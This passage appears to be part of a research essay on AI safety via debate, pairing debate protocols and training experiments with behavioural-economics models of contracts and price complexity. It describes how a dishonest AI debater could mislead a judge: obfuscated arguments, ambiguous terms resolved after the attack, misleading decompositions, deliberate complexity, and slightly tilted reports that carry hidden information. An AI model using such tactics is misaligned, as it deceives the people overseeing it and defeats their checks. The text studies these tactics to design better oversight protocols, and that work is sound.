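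These figures assume that the judge always judges the last sub-claim correctly. If he wrongly rejected one true sub-claim in 100, an honest Alice would lose at least one of 190 debates about 85% of the time. The organiser would then have to compare Alice's loss rate with the rate expected of an honest debater, instead of treating one loss as proof of a lie.

No protocol can do much better if it treats the judge as a black box that only answers questions. However a checker chooses its questions, there is a critical set that they will probably miss. Li and colleagues show that if every part of the argument has a fragility of at least ρ and the final questions are all different, a checker must ask the judge at least 0.9 × ρ^d questions to be right with probability 95%. With ρ = 4 and three levels, this is at least 58 questions. The limit applies even if Bob is honest and the checker can see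 the whole argument. To get around it, a protocol would have to exploit known structure in human judgment, or perhaps in Alice's limitations.

An argument that can tolerate some errors may not need a second debater. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) replaces the opponent with cryptographic methods that stop a single AI system from changing its account as the judge checks it. If the conclusion would survive errors in a fraction ε of the judge's answers, the judge needs to answer a number of questions roughly proportional to 1/ε in the most efficient version. If the conclusion depends on every answer being right, a judge without a second debater generally has to check them all. An opponent could save the judge that work by pointing to a wrong answer, but would have to find it first. The paper also gives a protocol for computations that a single wrong answer can upset, but it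 requires the source of answers to have a simple algebraic form, and nobody has shown that human judgment does.

### When the truth has only a fragile argument

The two debate protocols make obfuscated arguments lose, but they also make some true arguments lose. If Alice has no stable argument for a true answer, she loses as she would with a false one, so her defeat doesn't show that she was wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as erring on the side of safety, because no rule in their protocol could separate true arguments of this kind from false ones. An honest Alice needs only one stable argument to win, however many fragile ones exist.

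Barnes objected in a comment on the 2025 post that the protocol doesn't solve the examples in her original post. It still excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step. Her problem was how to tell honest arguments of this kind from dishonest ones, and rejecting both doesn't solve it.

Adding evidence doesn't necessarily make a lie easier to find. Chen and colleagues suggest making a task more robust by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This protects against occasional mistakes by the judge, but not against a lie about one necessary step. Suppose Alice supports each of ten steps with five studies, and the majority decides each step. To lie about one step, she has to misreport three of the 50 studies, so a random check of one study finds a lie with probability 3/50. Without the studies, a random check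 of one step would find it with probability 1/10. No other way of combining the studies raises the chance above 1/10, because Alice never has to misreport more than the five studies for that step.

In 2025, before the correction, Brown-Cohen and Irving argued that enough independent evidence could make an argument stable. Even where independence helps, someone has to establish that the evidence is independent, and they were unsure whether a human judge could.

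Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical sub-claims in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and use debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. This leaves out arguments that are fragile but hard to formalise, such as a long chain of physical reasoning in ordinary language.

Nobody knows how often true answers can be supported only by fragile arguments. Barnes thought it plausible that honest debaters in her experiments had used poor tactics and could have found more independent lines of evidence. Irving replied that later experiments on debate and similar methods had lacked the statistical power to detect obfuscated arguments. The failure to observe them since 2020 is therefore weak evidence that they are rare.

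### Training debaters to play these games

The theorems describe what skilled debaters would do, but training may not produce such debaters. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play a version of prover-estimator debate on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. The prover had to defend a proposed answer. Both debaters started as copies of a small open Llama model with 1 billion parameters. Larger commercial models acted as judge and decided the final sub-claims by majority vote over several checks.

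Training ran for up to 100 iterations, each with three debates per question. After every iteration, Guan and Hou trained the estimator to bring its probabilities closer to the judge's answers. They trained the prover with reinforcement learning only after every fifth iteration, so that the estimator had time to adapt.

Neither model showed clear improvement. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6, and its errors varied widely from one iteration to the next. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and it behaved almost exactly as it had before training. Results were similar with 3-billion and 8-billion-parameter models. In a sample debate after training with the 3-billion-parameter model, the sub-claims were barely relevant to the claims they were supposed to support. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level, although it had access to the passage.

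Guan and Hou report that debaters exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative play, and they argue that scale was not the only problem. Their measurements fit a simpler explanation, that the prover barely learned. It received only about 20 rounds of training in 100 iterations. Training the largest model for 120 iterations took four days, and limited computing power also kept the debates shallow. The experiment shows how hard the game is for small models to learn. Because Guan and Hou did not test obfuscated arguments, it does not show whether the protocol stops a skilled debater from hiding a flaw.

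There are also theoretical reasons why learning may fail. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) models debaters who don't know the judge's standards and have to learn them from his verdicts, without ever seeing the right answers. In some cases, opposing debaters never learn to answer correctly, but two cooperating debaters would do so after a fixed number of mistakes.

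Even occasional errors by the judge can lead the debaters to make many more mistakes. In some cases, cooperating debaters need to make only d mistakes if every verdict is correct, but k wrong verdicts force a number of mistakes proportional to d × k. By contrast, in ordinary online learning, where the learner is told the right answer after each attempt, k errors in those answers cause little more than k mistakes when k is large.

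## Contracts that exploit limited foresight, and moves in a debate that do the same

A judge can check the last step of an argument correctly and still reach the wrong verdict because of something he accepted several rounds earlier. Buyers make a similar mistake when they understand a contract but misjudge what they will do after signing it. Eliaz and Spiegler show how a monopolist can profit from this mistake.

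### What the signer expects to do

In their model, a customer signs a contract in one period and chooses an action a in the next, such as how much to gamble or borrow. The contract is a schedule t(a) that sets his payment for each action. He values actions by a function u when he signs and by a different function v when he acts. The firm knows his tastes will change, but he believes they will stay at u with probability θ, so θ measures his naivety, from 0 (fully sophisticated) to 1 (fully naive). The firm knows how θ varies across its customers, but not the θ of any particular one.

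The signer therefore has two possible futures in mind. If his tastes stay the same, he will choose the action aᵤ that maximises u(a) − t(a). If they change, he will choose aᵥ, which maximises v(a) − t(a). Eliaz and Spiegler call aᵤ the imaginary action and aᵥ the real action, because the firm knows that he will choose aᵥ. He values the contract at

θ[u(aᵤ) − t(aᵤ)] + (1 − θ)[u(aᵥ) − t(aᵥ)].

Both terms use u, because he judges his later behaviour by the tastes he has when he signs. The firm never collects the payment for the imaginary action, so it can make that payment very low, or even negative, to attract him. A contract is exploitative if t(aᵥ) > u(aᵥ), meaning he pays more for the real action than it was worth to him when he signed. Nobody who fully foresaw the change in their tastes would accept such a contract.

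### A casino's two offers

Suppose a visitor to a casino wants to play a slot machine once and will pay up to $6. After one game, he will pay up to $5 each for ten more. The casino offers him a choice between a standard price of $6 a game and a promotion in which the first game is free and ten more cost $49.99.

A fully naive visitor expects to play once whichever offer he takes, so he chooses the free game. He then finds that ten more games are worth $50 to him and pays $49.99 for them. He expected to play once (the imaginary action) but played eleven times (the real action). When he arrived, he would have valued that experience at $6.

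A fully sophisticated visitor knows that he would keep playing under the promotion, so he chooses the standard fare. After one game, another is worth $5 to him but costs $6, so he stops. The high price is a commitment device that holds him to his original plan.

The casino earns $49.99 from the naive visitor and $6 from the sophisticated one. It doesn't need to know which type a visitor is, because each picks the offer designed for him. A visitor in between, who believes he will stop after one game with probability θ, values the promotion at 6 − 49.99(1 − θ) dollars, so he takes it only if θ is at least 88%.

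### Who signs which contract

When naivety varies continuously, the firm's best menu divides customers at a cut-off level of naivety. There are always some customers below the cut-off, and they all take the same contract, which commits them to the action that is best by their tastes at signing, after allowing for the firm's costs. Customers above the cut-off take exploitative contracts. The more naive they are, the more the firm earns from them and the worse they do by their tastes at signing, although customers with similar levels of naivety may share a contract.

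One of Eliaz and Spiegler's examples resembles a free trial of an insurance plan. The customer sees no value in the cover until he has it, but once enrolled he would pay £100 to keep it. The insurer, which has no costs, sends him a £50 cheque that he can keep even if he cancels, and charges £100 for the cover. Anyone who is at least 50% sure he will cancel signs up. He then keeps the cover and is £50 out of pocket.

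A larger cheque also attracts people who are less naive, but the insurer earns less from each person who accepts. If θ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, a £50 cheque attracts half the people who receive the offer and earns £25 per offer. A £20 cheque attracts only the most naive fifth and earns £16 per offer.

Credit-card customers seem to make this mistake. Eliaz and Spiegler cite Lawrence Ausubel's study of two card offers with the same long-run interest rate. More people accepted an introductory rate of 4.9% for six months than one of 6.9% for nine months. But most of those who took the 4.9% rate later borrowed so much that the other offer would have cost them less.

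Exploitation depends on the firm and the customer disagreeing about the future. If both believed θ was the true probability, the firm would offer everyone the commitment contract. The change of tastes is less important, because a customer who fully endorses his later tastes can still lose if he underestimates how likely he is to have them.

In this model, a customer who is only slightly naive escapes exploitation, because he still thinks that his tastes will probably change. *Behavioral Contract Theory* (Kőszegi, 2014) describes a credit market where even slight naivety is costly. Borrowers know that they will be impatient but may underestimate how impatient. The lender sets a penalty for late repayment that borrowers will be just willing to pay when the time comes. A borrower who even slightly overestimates his future patience is sure that he will repay on time, so he ignores the penalty.

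### Why a rival may not warn the buyer

Gabaix and Laibson (2006), in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, show why a competitor may have no reason to expose such contracts, even though doing so might be expected to win customers. They study buyers who overlook the price of an extra, such as the ink for a printer. In one survey they cite, only 3% of printer owners said they had known the cost of printing when they bought the machine.

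In the main example, a Hilton hotel room costs $100 to supply. Guests don't think about extras such as parking and phone calls when they book, but later spend $20 on them. The extras cost the hotel nothing, so competition drives the room price down to $80. A rival called Transparent charges $100, makes its extras free, and advertises that Hilton charges for them.

A guest who sees the advertisement learns that he can avoid Hilton's extras, perhaps by taking taxis instead of renting a car and paying to park it. If he would pay $10 to avoid that inconvenience, Hilton now costs him $90 in all and Transparent costs $100, so he stays at Hilton. The advertisement has helped him and hurt Hilton, but it has brought Transparent no business. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing".

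The result requires enough naive guests to subsidise the informed ones. The share of naive guests must exceed the cost of avoiding the extras divided by their price, here $10/$20, or one half. If 60% of guests are naive, the room price is $88. Informed guests pay the equivalent of $98 and naive ones pay $108, so Transparent still can't attract the informed guests at $100. If only 40% are naive, the room would have to cost $92 and informed guests would pay the equivalent of $102. Transparent could then attract them, so hotels reveal what the extras cost and charge only $10 for them.

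Advertising is free in this model, and everyone who notices it believes it. The rival stays silent only because every hotel earns less from an informed customer than from a naive one. Kőszegi reports that later models often produce the same result.

### Terms whose meaning a debater fixes later

A debate judge who accepts a definition, a concession or a way of dividing up the question is doing something like signing a contract, because the debater may plan to use it in a way the judge does not expect.

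The best-documented case is the ambiguous term. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, gives the example of a debater who claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The debater says that three primes lie "between 0 and 5" and two lie "between 5 and 10". It lists 2, 3 and 5 if the opponent disputes the first count, and 5 and 7 if the opponent disputes the second. Either answer is acceptable alone, but together they count 5 twice.

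The general form is a claim with two readings, a true one that doesn't support the conclusion and a false one that does. The debater waits to see which part of the argument the opponent attacks before choosing a reading.

If a statement has only two possible meanings, the opponent can ask which one the debater intends. In human debates about physics problems, statements often had far more. One problem concerned floating ice with an air bubble inside, and the debaters argued about "the displacement due to the iceberg". The phrase could include or exclude the air, and it could refer to the volume below the waterline or to the water that the ice's weight would displace. Each debater had only 250 characters to set out an argument, and the judge could not punish every ambiguous statement because the honest debater made them too.

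Barnes and colleagues also saw dishonest debaters gain an advantage by breaking the problem down in a misleading way early in the debate, then filling in the parts with claims that were individually true. The honest side did worse when it could only attack this breakdown than when it presented its own case. Under the revised rules, both debaters therefore set out their cases at the same time and can object to the structure of an argument as well as to its individual claims.

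### How cross-examination fixes the meaning

Under the revised rules, a debater can question a copy of its opponent. The organiser copies the opponent's state just after it wrote the disputed statement. The copy therefore has no information about which part of the argument came under attack later, and can't tailor its answer to that attack. The question and the answer can each be up to 200 characters long. The questioner can ask roughly ten times and choose one answer to show the judge.

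In the prime-number debate, the opponent asks a copy of the debater what "between 5 and 10" means in terms of <, > and =. If the copy says "more than 5 and at most 10", the second count is false, because 7 is the only prime in that range. If it says 5 is included, the two ranges overlap and the counts can't simply be added. The opponent then attacks whichever part is false under that answer. If the copies disagree, the opponent can show the judge an answer that contradicts the debater's current position. A debater that chose between the two meanings by coin toss would give the same answer all ten times in only about one in 500 debates.

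In theory, cross-examination also lets debate settle more problems. Some computations pass through states too long to write in the transcript, so any description short enough for the judge fits many different states. Questioning copies of a debater can determine the details that the description leaves out. With ideal debaters, this extends debate from problems in PSPACE to those in NEXP, which contains PSPACE. Cross-examination does not solve the problem of obfuscated arguments, because their meaning is already clear.

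A drawback of the method is that the right to pick one answer out of ten exposes honest slips as well as lies. If an honest debater words its answer badly 5% of the time, ten questions produce at least one badly worded answer about 40% of the time. Showing the judge all ten answers would put the slip in context but take up more of his attention.

Barnes and colleagues also suspect that cross-examination creates a game with no equilibrium, because a debater now has a reason to be unpredictable to its opponent while still agreeing with its own copies. This might make training unstable. Another of their concerns is that the argument for cross-examination assumes each debater knows what the other knows, so that it can predict the answers of its opponent's copy. This is plausible if both debaters are copies of one model, but less so if they come from different developers.

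Organisers can save a copy of an AI system but not of a person, so Barnes and colleagues suggest two alternatives for human debaters. The debate could go back to an earlier round whenever an answer surprises the opponent, though this depends on good faith. Or each debater could have a teammate who leaves the room and later answers questions about statements made before the disputed point. They had not tried the team version. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in *Cognitive Science*, notes that more recent debate experiments with people have not used cross-examination, and lists replicating its benefit as an open problem.

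### Whether the judge is bound

The customer in Eliaz and Spiegler's model cannot leave the contract, even if he regrets it by the time he acts. Some contracts would fail if the customer could leave. In an example from Kőszegi's survey, a shop pays a smoker in advance and then sells him overpriced cigarettes. The high price would help him smoke less, but not if he can buy cigarettes elsewhere.

The judge of an open-ended debate is free in the same way. He can reread the transcript, decide he should never have accepted a definition, and ignore it. Only his own habits would make him keep using it. One of these habits could be anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to the first information received. Liu and colleagues found that arguments designed to exploit anchoring moved verdicts by 9.2 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2.4 to 20.4, so the experiment can't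 establish whether anchoring alone had any effect.

Structured debates restrict the judge more. Under Barnes and colleagues' rules, each round examines one disputed objection from the previous round, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate. The judge may read the earlier rounds for context, but he rules mainly on the last one. If a misleading decomposition has led the debate to a sub-claim that happens to be true, he can judge that sub-claim correctly and still reward a false answer. The structure creates this problem while solving the one Barnes and colleagues introduced it to solve, which was dishonest debaters changing the subject.

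A binding commitment can also protect the judge, as the standard fare protects the sophisticated gambler. Before accepting a definition, he could write down how it applies to a few test cases and hold himself to those answers. Another safeguard would be to limit the harm a single early decision can do. Kőszegi describes a similar remedy for credit markets, where banning large penalties for small lapses often leaves borrowers better off.

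### Who predicts the judge better

Eliaz and Spiegler think it reasonable to assume that a firm with an "army of marketing experts" understands customers' changing tastes better than some customers do. The customer must also be unaware of this or think he is an exception, because otherwise the offer itself would make him suspicious.

A debater in training can learn even more about its judge. The Google DeepMind run used the same judge model throughout, so the debaters repeatedly faced the same habits. Training rewards moves that exploit those habits, even if the debater never explicitly predicts what the judge will do. A debater can learn much less from a person who judges only a few debates, although the debater may already know a lot about people in general.

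Kőszegi distinguishes buyers who are wrong about what is in a contract from buyers who are wrong about their own later behaviour. A judge misled by the ambiguous word "between" is wrong about what he has accepted, much like a hotel guest who overlooks the price of parking, so the example does not show that judges mispredict themselves. A judge who did, like Eliaz and Spiegler's gambler, would understand a rule but apply it differently from how he expected.

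For example, a debater with a false answer might propose that claims without a source should not count. The judge expects to make exceptions for common knowledge, but the debater expects him to apply the rule strictly. Suppose he gives the right verdict in 70% of debates without the rule, in 80% if he applies it with exceptions, and in only 50% if he applies it strictly, because the honest side relies on common knowledge. If he thinks he will make exceptions with probability θ, he accepts the rule when

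80θ + 50(1 − θ) > 70,

that is, when θ is above 2/3.

The dishonest debater wins 30% of the time without the rule. With the rule, it wins 20% of the time if the judge makes exceptions and 50% if the judge is strict. The debater gains from the rule only if the probability of exceptions is below 2/3. If the judge and the debater agreed on this probability, the judge would never accept a rule that the dishonest debater gained by proposing. This matches Eliaz and Spiegler's result that exploitation disappears when both sides have the same beliefs.

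If the judge sometimes behaves as he expected, the trap can hurt the debater who set it. Eliaz and Spiegler find the same effect in a version of their model where some customers keep their original tastes. The firm then has to pay for some of the gifts it offers, so it exploits fewer people.

An experimenter could fairly easily test whether judges mispredict their own judgments. When judges accept a definition or standard, the experimenter could ask how they would apply it to a particular case, then put that case to them later in the debate.

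### Whether the opponent gains by warning

The curse of debiasing does not carry over to a zero-sum debate. A hotel guest who heeds Transparent's warning can use it to get a better deal from Hilton, but a judge can only favour one debater at the other's expense. If he heeds a warning and avoids a trap, the whole benefit goes to the side that warned him. In the citation-rule example, the honest debater's chance of winning rises from 50% to 70% if it persuades the judge not to adopt the rule. If he began 80% sure that he would make exceptions, lowering this to 60% is enough, so the debater doesn't have to convince him that he will be strict.

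The dishonest debater has the same incentive to warn against a rule that would help the truth. If both sides object to every proposal that might hurt them, the judge learns nothing from an objection alone. He needs a reason he can check, and cross-examination can supply one when the problem is an ambiguous term.

The opponent also has to see the trap, preferably before the judge accepts it. Kőszegi observes that exploitative terms usually have some plausible legitimate purpose, perhaps because customers would be suspicious of terms without one. A late fee, for example, also encourages people to pay on time. A trap in a debate would probably look like an ordinary definition for the same reason. How much the opponent must foresee depends on the protocol. In prover-estimator debate, the strategy that defeats a dishonest Alice may depend in a complicated way on Alice's own strategy. Li and colleagues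 avoid this in their protocol, where honesty is a dominant strategy.

Even if the opponent sees the trap, the judge may not understand the warning. In the iceberg debate, the honest side could point out that its opponent had used a phrase in one sense to support the conclusion and was now defending it in another. Barnes and colleagues found that such explanations did not work reliably, and they expected them to work less well when the concepts were less familiar. In their early unstructured debates, even very able and motivated judges who spent about an hour on a question did not reliably reach the right answer.

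Liu and colleagues' experiment does not measure how much a warning helps, because the unmanipulated side never pointed out its opponent's rhetorical tricks. The experimenters also asked participants about bias only after the verdicts, to avoid alerting them.

A debater also has no reason to warn the judge about something that doesn't affect who wins. Holland and colleagues study a debater that wins honestly but also tries to convey something unrelated to the question. It can choose which true claims to present and how to frame and order them. In the protocol they analyse, the debater reports a series of probabilities, and the opponent can win by showing that one of them is too far from the truth. If the debater tilts each report slightly, it stays within the permitted error and keeps nearly the same chance of winning, but the information it conveys can grow in proportion to the number of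 rounds. They propose that the opponent also check for errors that persist in one direction over several rounds, which leaves the debater less room to do this but gives the judge more to verify.

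## How much complexity the models predict

A seller can confuse buyers by using a different format from its rival, or by using a format so complicated that buyers cannot compare two offers even when both are in it. An example of the second is two mortgages that each combine an interest rate with several fees. Piccione and Spiegler mostly assume that buyers can compare any two prices in the same format, which excludes the mortgage case. Chioveanu and Zhou (2009), in *Price Competition with Consumer Confusion*, allow for both kinds of confusion and ask how often firms choose the complicated format.

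### Why neither format is stable

Two firms again sell a product that is worth £1 and costs nothing to make. Each chooses a price and either a simple or a complex format. The share of buyers who cannot compare the two offers is:

| | Rival uses the simple format | Rival uses the complex format |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses the simple format | 0 | a₁ |
| Firm uses the complex format | a₁ | a₂ |

Confused buyers pick a firm at random, and the others buy the cheaper product. With two firms, this produces the same sales as Piccione and Spiegler's rule that a confused buyer stays with his current firm.

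Suppose a₁ = 0.4 and a₂ = 0.6. If both firms always use the simple format, competition drives the price to zero. A firm could then switch to the complex format, charge £1 and earn 20p per buyer in the market from its half of the confused 40%. If both always use the complex format, each earns 30p per buyer and the lowest price either charges is about 43p. A firm that switched to the simple format at that price would confuse fewer buyers, win all the buyers who weren't confused and earn 34p. If one firm always uses the simple format and the other always uses the complex one, each earns 20p and the lowest price is 25p. The complex firm could earn 25p by switching to the simple format and charging that price, since every buyer would then choose it.

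The firms therefore randomise. Each uses the complex format with probability a₁/a₂, which is two-thirds here, and earns a₁(1 − a₁/(2a₂)), or about 27p. Simple offers cost between 31p and 50p and complex ones between 50p and £1, so the more expensive offers are again harder to compare.

Firms use the complex format less often as it becomes more confusing. If a₂ rises from 0.6 to 0.8, they use it only half the time. A rival using the complex format charges more, so undercutting it with a simple offer is more profitable. Buyers are still worse off, because each firm's profit rises to 30p.

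If a difference in format confuses buyers more than complexity does (a₁ > a₂), price and format are unrelated. With a₁ = 0.6 and a₂ = 0.4, firms use the complex format three-quarters of the time, whatever price they charge. Chioveanu and Zhou suggest that supermarket discounts fit this case, since no type of discount seems reliably cheaper than another.

### What happens as firms enter

With three or more firms, the modelled buyer rules out any offer that he can see is dearer than another, then picks at random from the rest. Suppose that nobody can compare two complex offers, but only 5% of buyers cannot compare a simple offer with a complex one. Chioveanu and Zhou's formulas give:

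| Firms | Share of offers in the complex format | Firms' combined profit per buyer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 9.8p |
| 3 | 18% | 9.9p |
| 4 | 30% | 9.9p |
| 10 | 59% | 8.0p |
| Very many | Almost 100% | 5p |

As more firms enter the market, a firm with a simple offer is more likely to be undercut by another simple offer. The complex format protects a firm however many others use it, so firms switch to it. Their combined profit never falls to zero, because 5% of buyers cannot tell that the few simple offers are cheaper. These buyers pick at random and almost always pay £1 for a complex offer.

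When the number of firms rises from two to four, the extra complexity slightly outweighs the extra competition, and buyers pay a little more. The increase is a fraction of a penny here, and it is also small in the other example that Chioveanu and Zhou plot. They cite the real market for American S&P index funds, where the average price rose as concentration fell between 1995 and 1999.

Different formats alone would not protect profits in a market with many firms. If both formats are simple but nobody can convert between them, combined profit falls from 50p with two firms to about 1p with ten.

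In *Strategic price complexity in retail financial markets*, Carlin (2009) also finds that prices can stay above cost, and may rise, as more firms enter. In his model, when a firm makes its prices more complex, the whole market becomes harder to understand and fewer buyers know the prices. High-priced firms add complexity, while low-priced firms avoid it.

Carlin assumes that each complex offer adds the same amount of confusion. *A More General Model of Price Complexity* (Chioveanu, 2018) relaxes this assumption. When there are very many firms, they still use complexity almost all the time, but its effect on buyers depends on how confusion builds up. If the first few complex offers cause most of the confusion, the firms' combined profit approaches its maximum. If each complex offer adds more confusion than the last, a few simple offers remove most of it, and combined profit approaches zero.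 The amount of complexity in a market is therefore a poor guide to how buyers fare. When buyers are better informed, they pay less in this model, but firms use complexity just as often.

### Buyers who avoid complexity

These predictions depend on confused buyers choosing at random. Edwards (2018), in *Pricing and obfuscation with complexity averse consumers*, instead assumes that some of them choose the simpler firm. In one of his examples, 75% of buyers understand the prices if both firms are simple, 50% if one is complex and 25% if both are.

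| Share of confused buyers who favour the simpler seller | How often firms are simple | Each firm's profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 31p |
| A quarter | 75% | 23p |
| Half or more | 100% | 12.5p |

Competition can therefore eliminate complexity, but only if some buyers are confused even by simple offers. If every buyer could compare two simple offers, firms would earn nothing when both made them, and one firm would go back to complexity. So educating buyers can backfire. If half the confused buyers favour simplicity and everybody learns to compare two simple offers, firms start using complexity a third of the time and each firm's profit rises from 12.5p to 21p.

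The predictions also depend on whether firms choose their complexity before their prices. If they do, the simpler firm charges more on average, because it can rely on the buyers who avoid complexity. In the example, both firms then stay complex unless more than half of the confused buyers favour simplicity.

*Spurious complexity and common standards in markets for consumer goods* (Gaudeul and Sugden, 2009) describes a related restraint on complexity, which arises when buyers consider only the offers that are easiest to compare. Like buyers' preference for shared pricing standards, this restraint requires at least three sellers.

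### What sellers did in the laboratory

*Buyer confusion and market prices* (Kalayci and Potters, 2011) reports an experiment in which two sellers could add attributes to a product at no cost and without changing its value. Buyers made more mistakes and prices were higher when products had more attributes. Prices were also higher with human buyers than with computer programs that never made mistakes.

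Kalayci then tested Carlin's model in *Price complexity and buyer confusion in markets*, where sellers could split a price into one, two or three parts. Sellers with high prices chose complexity more often than those with low prices when simulated buyers behaved as Carlin assumes, but the evidence was weaker with human buyers. Further experiments in *Essays in Behavioral Industrial Organization* (Kalayci, 2011) compared markets with two and three sellers. Adding a third seller lowered prices but, contrary to Carlin's prediction, did not lead each seller to use more complexity.

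*Price Complexity in Laboratory Markets* (Beckett 2024) reports experiments for the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in which sellers could make prices much more complex. In the main experiment, 216 people traded in markets of two sellers and two buyers. The product was worth 800 tokens to a buyer and cost the seller 100. Buyers saw the parts of each price but had to add them up themselves.

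| Maximum number of parts in a price | Purchases from the dearer seller | Average price paid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | 159 tokens |
| 8 | 12.3% | 236 tokens |
| 16 | 17.8% | 272 tokens |

Sellers used most of the complexity available to them, and those with higher prices tended to use more. Convenience may explain some of this, because sellers could click a button to split a total price randomly among its parts.

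Beckett also used the buyers' choices to estimate a seller's most profitable reply to each move by its rival. If the rival charged 101 tokens in the simplest possible way, the best reply was to charge about 115 with as much complexity as possible and rely on buyers' mistakes. If the rival's price was high and complex, the best reply was a lower, simpler price. The best replies formed a cycle, much as in Chioveanu and Zhou's model, where no fixed pair of formats is stable.

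Another experiment by Beckett compared two sellers with four. When prices had up to 16 parts, the extra sellers cut the average price paid from 348 tokens to 165, but the share of mistaken purchases rose from 14% to 28%. Part of that rise comes from having more sellers to choose from, because a buyer who picks at random is wrong half the time with two sellers and three quarters of the time with four.

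*Obfuscation in Competitive Markets* (Fehr and Wu, 2025) gives the clearest sign that buyers can resist complexity. Six sellers offered phones to ten buyers over 20 rounds and could add up to six extra features, each with its own value and price. Buyers had to click to see each feature and paid a small cost for every second they spent looking.

In six markets, the features cost as much to provide as they were worth, so they added only complexity. Complexity stayed high in three of these markets and fell sharply in the other three. In the last five rounds of those three, the average phone on offer had 2.3 features, the average phone sold had 1.4, and buyers received almost all the gains from trade. These buyers had avoided phones with many features, even when simpler phones had the same price and value.

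Complexity persisted when the features were worth more than they cost. Buyers received about two thirds of the possible gains, compared with 97% when the screen showed each phone's overall value. Sellers tended to place the worst features last, where fewer buyers would see them.

Fehr and Wu asked buyers how good a deal phones with more features were. Buyers in markets where the features added no value correctly said they were a worse deal, and buyers in markets where the features did add value correctly said they were a better one. People can evidently learn to treat complexity as a clue to how good a deal is, but what they learn depends on the market.

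Grubb describes evidence from outside the laboratory, in a study of Portuguese driving schools. Schools that listed a separate price for each part of a course tended to charge more, and this pricing was more common in less concentrated markets. Both facts fit Carlin's model, though neither shows that competition caused the complexity. Overall, the evidence that sellers with high prices choose complexity is stronger than the evidence that each seller uses more of it when there are more rivals.

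### A true and a false case

In a debate with fixed roles, the formats could be a plain argument and a dense technical one. Suppose either side can use either format, the judge tosses a coin when confused, and a₂ is greater than a₁. The chance of confusion is then 0, a₁ or a₂, as in the market, and the judge's accuracy is 1 minus half that chance.

The false side always prefers the complex format. It raises the chance of confusion from 0 to a₁ if the true side is simple, and from a₁ to a₂ if the true side is complex. The true side always prefers the simple format for the same reason. The judge's accuracy is therefore

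1 − a₁/2,

which is 80% for a₁ = 0.4. The value of a₂ makes no difference, because the true side never uses the complex format.

Neither side has a reason to randomise as the firms do, so training should not produce the cycles that Beckett found.

The result changes if a₁ is greater than a₂, because the false side then wants to use a different format from the true side, while the true side wants to use the same one. Both therefore randomise. With a₁ = 0.6 and a₂ = 0.4, each side uses the complex format 75% of the time, and the judge is right 77.5% of the time.

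### When complexity gives the liar away

If a₂ is greater than a₁, the false side is always the complex one. A judge who knew this could ignore the arguments, choose the simpler side and always be right.

The modelled buyers never reason this way, just as buyers in Piccione and Spiegler's market never learn to avoid the obscure currencies. Chioveanu and Zhou suggest that buyers may not yet have noticed the pattern, perhaps because they rarely buy the product, or that some are permanently naive. When price and format are unrelated, even a rational buyer may decide that comparing isn't worth the effort. In one example, where the effort costs different buyers between £0 and £1, about 90% don't compare. Carlin rules out the inference by assuming that buyers can see the market's overall complexity but not each firm's.

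Carlin's assumption would make little sense in a debate, where the judge can see who wrote what. More plausibly, the judge hasn't noticed the pattern. A person who judges a few debates and never learns the right answers can't discover it, and neither can an AI judge that stays the same throughout training, but somebody could tell them about it.

Suppose the judge now sides with the simpler argument whenever he is confused, and tosses a coin only if the two are equally simple. If he could always compare two simple arguments, the false side would always lose. More realistically, he might sometimes fail to compare them, say with probability a₀ = 0.1. The false side then has to argue as simply as the true side, because it can win only when he fails to compare two simple arguments. With this rule, his accuracy rises from 80% to 95%.

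The judge doesn't have to favour the simpler side every time he is confused. If he does so in a share δ of those cases, the false side wins a₁(1 − δ)/2 of debates by being complex and a₀/2 by being simple. It therefore stops being complex once δ exceeds 1 − a₀/a₁, which is 75% here. The firms in Edwards's model switch to simplicity at the same threshold when they choose complexity and prices together.

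### When the truth is complicated

The rule does harm when the true answer has no simple defence, and the complexity of the case for it is therefore more than a matter of format. For example, a proof may need a technical lemma, while the false answer fits in a sentence.

With a₀ = 0.1, a₁ = 0.4 and a₂ = 0.6, the judge's accuracy is:

| When confused, the judge | The truth can be put simply | The truth has to be complex |
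|---|---|---|
| tosses a coin | 80% | 70% |
| favours the simpler side | 95% | 60% |

In the bottom right cell, the false side argues simply and wins whenever the judge is confused. If pairing a simple argument with a complex one confused the judge more than half the time, he would be wrong more often than right.

With these numbers, the rule improves his overall accuracy unless the truth has to be complex in more than 60% of debates. That share could easily be high, because AI debate is meant for difficult questions.

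A judge could also learn the opposite, as Fehr and Wu's buyers did in the markets where extra features were valuable. If he came to favour the more complex side when confused, both sides would write complex arguments, even where the truth could be put simply. He would then be right 70% of the time, which is less often than if he tossed a coin whenever the truth was simple.

### Predictions for debate experiments

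The easiest prediction to test is that a debater assigned the false answer will write more complex arguments than one assigned the true answer, and that the gap will grow as both learn what wins. This prediction assumes that two complex arguments are harder to compare than a simple and a complex one, that either side could argue in either format, and that the judge does not penalise complexity. An experimenter could check the first assumption beforehand by assigning formats at random and measuring a₁ and a₂. If a₁ is larger, both sides' arguments should be equally complex.

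The market prediction that more competitors bring more complexity should not hold with fixed roles, because each false debater already uses the complex format all the time. But adding false debaters should lower the judge's accuracy. If three debaters defend three different false answers against one true one, a confused judge picks the truth only a quarter of the time, and accuracy falls from 80% to 70%. This assumes that a confused judge chooses at random and that comparing the false answers with one another doesn't rule any of them out.

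Extra debaters on the true side would help the judge. Suppose two debaters defend the truth, one simply and one in the complex format, against two complex defences of the false answer. If the two sources of confusion are independent, as Chioveanu and Zhou assume, the judge is unable to make either kind of comparison only 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% of the time. In those cases he guesses and is wrong half the time, so his overall accuracy is 88%. The second true debater therefore has a reason to use the complex format that a lone true debater lacks.

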